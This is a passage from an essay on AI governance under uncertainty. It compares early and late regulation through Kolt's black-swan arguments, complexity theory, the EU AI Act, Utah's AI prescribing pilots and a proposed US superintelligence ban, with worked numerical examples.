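A system can also change the data people use to judge it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* mentions programs that predict house prices and influence them by doing so. Suppose a program's estimates are always 10 per cent above the sale prices it learned from, and houses sell for the average of the estimate and what buyers would otherwise have paid. A house worth £200,000 gets an estimate of £220,000 and sells for £210,000. Anyone who checks the estimate against the sale will find an error of £10,000, although the real error is £20,000. The next estimate starts from £210,000, and after enough rounds such houses sell for about £222,000.

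Correcting the program would then cut prices by 10 per cent, and everyone who had bought at the higher price would have reason to object. Petrol station owners whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software have a similar interest in keeping it.

Regimes do not always become hard to change, however. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned answers written with it because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and there were too many to check. The ban was easy because nobody yet depended on those answers, but it dealt with only one of the harms. It could not stop people from taking their questions to ChatGPT instead of the forum, a danger to the forum that Kolt also discusses.

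Premise 4, that regimes are hard to change once people depend on them, is therefore plausible where software has replaced skilled staff or shapes its own evidence. It is less plausible where the old way of doing things still exists.

### What creativity does to the dilemma

Waiting to govern a system is riskier if the system is creative. Its useful discoveries attract more users, and an unexpected kind of harm may take longer to notice because nobody is looking for it. But a rule written early is also more likely to miss the harms that a creative system causes.

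People have often found ways around such rules without software. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) gives the example of European Union law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes, to get crops with the traits they wanted. These crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covered. A program that searches for the most profitable option a rule allows could find such substitutes much faster.

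An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A government is adopting a system that has a 20 per cent chance of proving so harmful that the government will have to replace it. An early rule would cost £2 million and would prevent the harm only if it covered the kind of harm that would otherwise occur. The government could instead spend £6 million on keeping its old staff and records. Replacing the system would then cost only £10 million, whatever the harm.

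| | Chance that the rule fits the harm | Cost of replacement without the old staff | Expected saving from the rule | Expected saving from keeping the old staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar software | 50% | £50 million | £5 million | £8 million |
| Creative system | 10% | £100 million | £2 million | £18 million |

For familiar software, the rule gains £3 million after its cost, slightly more than the £2 million gained by keeping the staff. For the creative system, the rule only breaks even, while keeping the staff gains £12 million. Different numbers could favour the rule, but the example shows that a stronger reason to act early need not be a stronger reason to make rules early. The example leaves out any harm people suffer before the government replaces the system, including deaths, which keeping the old staff and records cannot undo.

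### The case for acting early

Kolt is most concerned with harms of that kind. He borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb for an event with extreme effects that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt imagines attackers exploiting a flaw in AI systems that control aviation safety, causing a disaster on the scale of 9/11 and then a war. No payment could make up for this, so the only sensible course is to try to prevent it. He adds that prevention can be much cheaper than repair and can leave governments free to choose differently later.

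He asks governments to do five things:

- **Anticipate large harms.** Officials would measure what the leading systems can do, make developers report the results of audits, and protect and reward whistleblowers.
- **Use several unrelated safeguards.** For example, chip makers could vet their customers, developers could face a tax that encourages safety work, and regulators could compete.
- **Make oversight scalable**, mainly by paying for automated ways to audit automated decisions.
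- **Experiment with regulation.** A government could pay people to find flaws in risky systems, vary the rewards at random, and then plant some flaws to see whether anyone reports them.
- **Give more weight to the worst outcomes** when comparing costs and benefits.

The safeguards need to be unrelated because similar ones may fail together. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail for the same reason.

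To address the worst outcomes, Kolt draws on the maximin principle, which means choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Kolt uses, considers the principle a poor guide to most policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities. However, applying it requires knowing what the worst results are. If the strong reading of premise 2 is right, and nobody can name even the kinds of thing a system will find, the comparison may leave out the result that matters most. Kolt's other proposals mostly avoid this problem, because a government can measure capabilities and train auditors without knowing which disaster it is preparing for.

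In *Lessons from complexity theory*, Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen call for early and scalable regulatory powers. They also want regulators to act on less evidence, because damage in closely connected systems can multiply while the burdens of precautions only add together. For instance, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, without waiting for the final report.

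Suppose a possible fault in a widely used trading tool has done £1 million of damage, and investigators need four weeks to find out whether it is real. Suspending the tool for those weeks would cost £2 million. If the damage from a real fault doubles every week, waiting adds £15 million, so suspension is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If the damage grows by only £1 million a week, waiting adds £4 million and the chance must be above 50 per cent.

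The regulator therefore needs some idea of how fast harm would spread, but does not need to know what the fault is. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen suggest looking at how closely a system is connected to others, which officials can often find out beforehand. They see less need for precaution with a system that works in isolation.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) worries more about how companies respond to rules. In Paz's main scenario, a government requires strict checks on any "high-risk" hiring system. Firms then split the hiring decision among several programs and people so that no single part counts as high-risk. Each part passes its audit, but the whole process still discriminates.

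A selection process can fall below a fairness threshold even when each of its stages meets it. American regulators generally treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of another's. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and at each of three stages the women's pass rate is 90 per cent of the men's. Every stage meets the threshold, but only about 73 women get through all three for every 100 men, which is below four fifths.

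Paz wants governments to treat every rule as provisional and decide from the start how they will revise or withdraw it. They would simulate a rule's effects before adopting it, and then measure outcomes across the whole process. The hiring scenario is invented, so it shows how a rule could fail but not how often rules do. But Calvano and colleagues' work on pricing programs is a good precedent for simulation.

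Paz also warns that early interventions can themselves set a system on a course that is hard for later regulation to correct. Laws, too, create dependence and vested interests. In Paz's scenario, small firms leave the market because they cannot afford to comply, and the large firms that remain have little reason to want simpler rules. But rules that are easier to change may not last. President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI in January 2025, only 15 months after his predecessor issued it.

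### The case for another course

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) objects to early rules because people know so little when they make them. She distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk because it knows every possible result of a roulette wheel and how likely each one is. People who release a general-purpose AI system into a changing society face uncertainty because they cannot list the possible results. Howell concludes that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses, ways to remedy harm and, arguably, insurance.

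She is right about rules that work by naming a harm. But a rule can also limit what a system can do. For example, the monthly spending cap on the council's purchasing agent works even against kinds of fraud that nobody has imagined yet.

Insurance also requires some foresight. An insurer that cannot estimate claims will probably charge high premiums, cap its payments or exclude unfamiliar cases. No insurer could pay for the war in Kolt's example. Howell could reply that somebody has already thought of the risk of an attack on aviation systems, and that an unknown disaster might get past all of Kolt's safeguards as well. This is a fair objection to Kolt's confidence in anticipation, but not to measures that would limit the damage from any disaster.

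Wang and Barocas want governments to regulate what people use AI for and what effects it has, rather than the technology. One model can rank job applicants, write a children's story and draft a contract. A rule for all three uses can refer only to technical features, such as how much computing power went into training the model. These features are poor guides to harm, since a computing threshold might cover a harmless climate model and miss a small program that spreads misinformation. But officials who already oversee lending know what a harmful loan looks like, whatever software approved it.

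They would still allow rules about the technology itself if regulating its uses is clearly impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and if the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Their main example is catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons, so their position is closer to Kolt's than it first appears.

The remaining disagreement is about evidence. A black swan may not look plausible until it happens, so requiring evidence could exclude the events Kolt fears most. But without that requirement, anyone could justify a ban by imagining a disaster. The complexity researchers' approach partly resolves this, because a regulator can require strong evidence that a system is closely connected to others while accepting weak evidence about how it might fail.

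Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to make testing faster. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

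They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on controlling the models. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. For example, a hospital that regularly practises working from paper records can cope with a computer failure whether the cause is a flood, a criminal or an AI agent, so nobody has to predict the cause.

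Supporters of early action can answer that organisations that are slow to adopt a system will probably be slow to give it up too. Slow adoption gives governments more time before a regime becomes hard to change, but does not make it easier to change after that. Resilience also has limits, because a society may be unable to recover from the worst disasters. Yet even a government that accepts the argument of Kapoor and colleagues has to start early, because reforming a medical regulator or training hospital staff takes years.

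### How much foresight each measure needs

"Early governance" covers measures that require very different amounts of knowledge.

| Measure | What people need to know beforehand | What happens if a harm is unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Which systems or uses to give up | The ban prevents it only if it would have come from something on the list |
| Licence | What to test before approval | The system may pass every test |
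| Limits on permitted actions | Which actions are acceptable, alone and together | It cannot go beyond what those actions can do |
| Staged release | How many cases to check, and for what | It affects few people if it appears early |
| Monitoring and reporting | What to record | Somebody may notice it and respond |
| Duty to compensate | Which losses count, and who pays | Victims get money if they can show what caused the loss and the payer can afford it |

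Bans vary most in how much legislators need to know about the harm in advance. To ban one dangerous use, they have to think of it first. They can ban a whole class of system while knowing very little about the harm, but they have to be confident that the safety gained is worth more than the benefits lost.

Measures that need little foresight usually take effect late. Reporting and compensation, for example, can deal with almost any surprise, but only after it has hurt somebody. Limits on permitted actions can prevent harm without anyone having to list the possible harms first, but they can also rule out useful discoveries like C-Path's.

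A government can combine these measures, and Utah has tried using most of them at once. Sheth and colleagues call for safety work before deployment, which would use the measures that act early, while Howell's proposals rely mainly on those that act late.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

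1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the system's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a sample each week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the state's rules for such pilots. A system must normally reach a set rate of agreement with the doctors who check it before supervision loosens. It must hand a case to a person if there is any safety concern or the patient asks. The company must report every month and have insurance or money set aside for claims, and patients keep their usual right to sue. The state can end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

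The early checks are good at finding common errors but less likely to find rare ones. If the system makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 20, there is a 99 per cent chance of at least one among the first 100 patients. If it harms one patient in 1,000, the chance is only about 10 per cent among the first 100 and 39 per cent among the first 500. The short list of treatments therefore probably does more than the doctors' reviews to protect patients from rare harms, because a wrongly chosen acne cream will seldom do serious damage. For the same reason, the office is less willing to test any use in which a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled drugs from every prescribing pilot so far.

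An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, shows how such terms can change. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The original agreement allowed supervision to loosen after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now requires 250 within each group of drugs. This provides much better evidence, because 250 correct renewals of one kind of drug may be little evidence of how well the system handles another. The state also removed two drugs from the list of drugs covered. It could make these changes quickly because the terms were in an agreement with one company rather than in a statute.

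The pilots might still create dependence. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, and patients who get used to that price may object if the state ends the service. The state can grant two 12-month extensions, so a pilot could last three years. For now, Utah's doctors can still treat acne, so going back would be fairly easy.

The acne pilot is a good model for narrow tasks, but it does not test the hard case of an agent with access to a company's accounts, email and suppliers. A system that picks from a short list of creams has little room to be creative, and the state could name the main dangers beforehand, which nobody could do for such an agent.

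### A European list and an American ban

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It bans a few uses outright and puts strict requirements on high-risk ones in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. This part of the Act relies on legislators predicting where harm will occur. The European Commission can add high-risk uses without a new law, but only if they fall within those eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already there. The Act can therefore adapt fairly easily if a new danger is of a familiar kind, as on the mild reading of premise 2. If the danger is outside the eight areas, as with software that sets petrol prices, the Union has to amend the Act itself.

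The Act also has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it defines partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. *Lessons from complexity theory* objects that this definition largely ignores how unpredictable such systems are. The word "actual" covers unforeseen effects once they have happened, though that may be too late. Other parts of the Act rely less on foresight. Companies must monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents, which can reveal harms that nobody listed.

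Dangers take time to regulate even after lawmakers have listed them. The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, quoted by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, said the proposed changes would "let loose unsafe AI systems".

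US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. As Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

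The bill addresses the extreme case of the late side of Collingridge's dilemma, in which people might have no chance to correct a mistake once they had discovered it. It requires almost no foresight about what a superintelligent system would do, but a great deal about which traits lead to superintelligence. Legislators could allow a dangerous system if they leave a trait off the list, or ban useful systems that people already understand fairly well if they define a trait too broadly. The headline criticizes the bill for the second mistake.

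In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. It would put fewer existing products at risk, but legislators would have to decide how much of the development work an AI system may do. Developers already use AI to write much of their code, so a ban on any AI help would stop most current development, while a ban on fully automatic improvement might not apply until no human researchers were involved.
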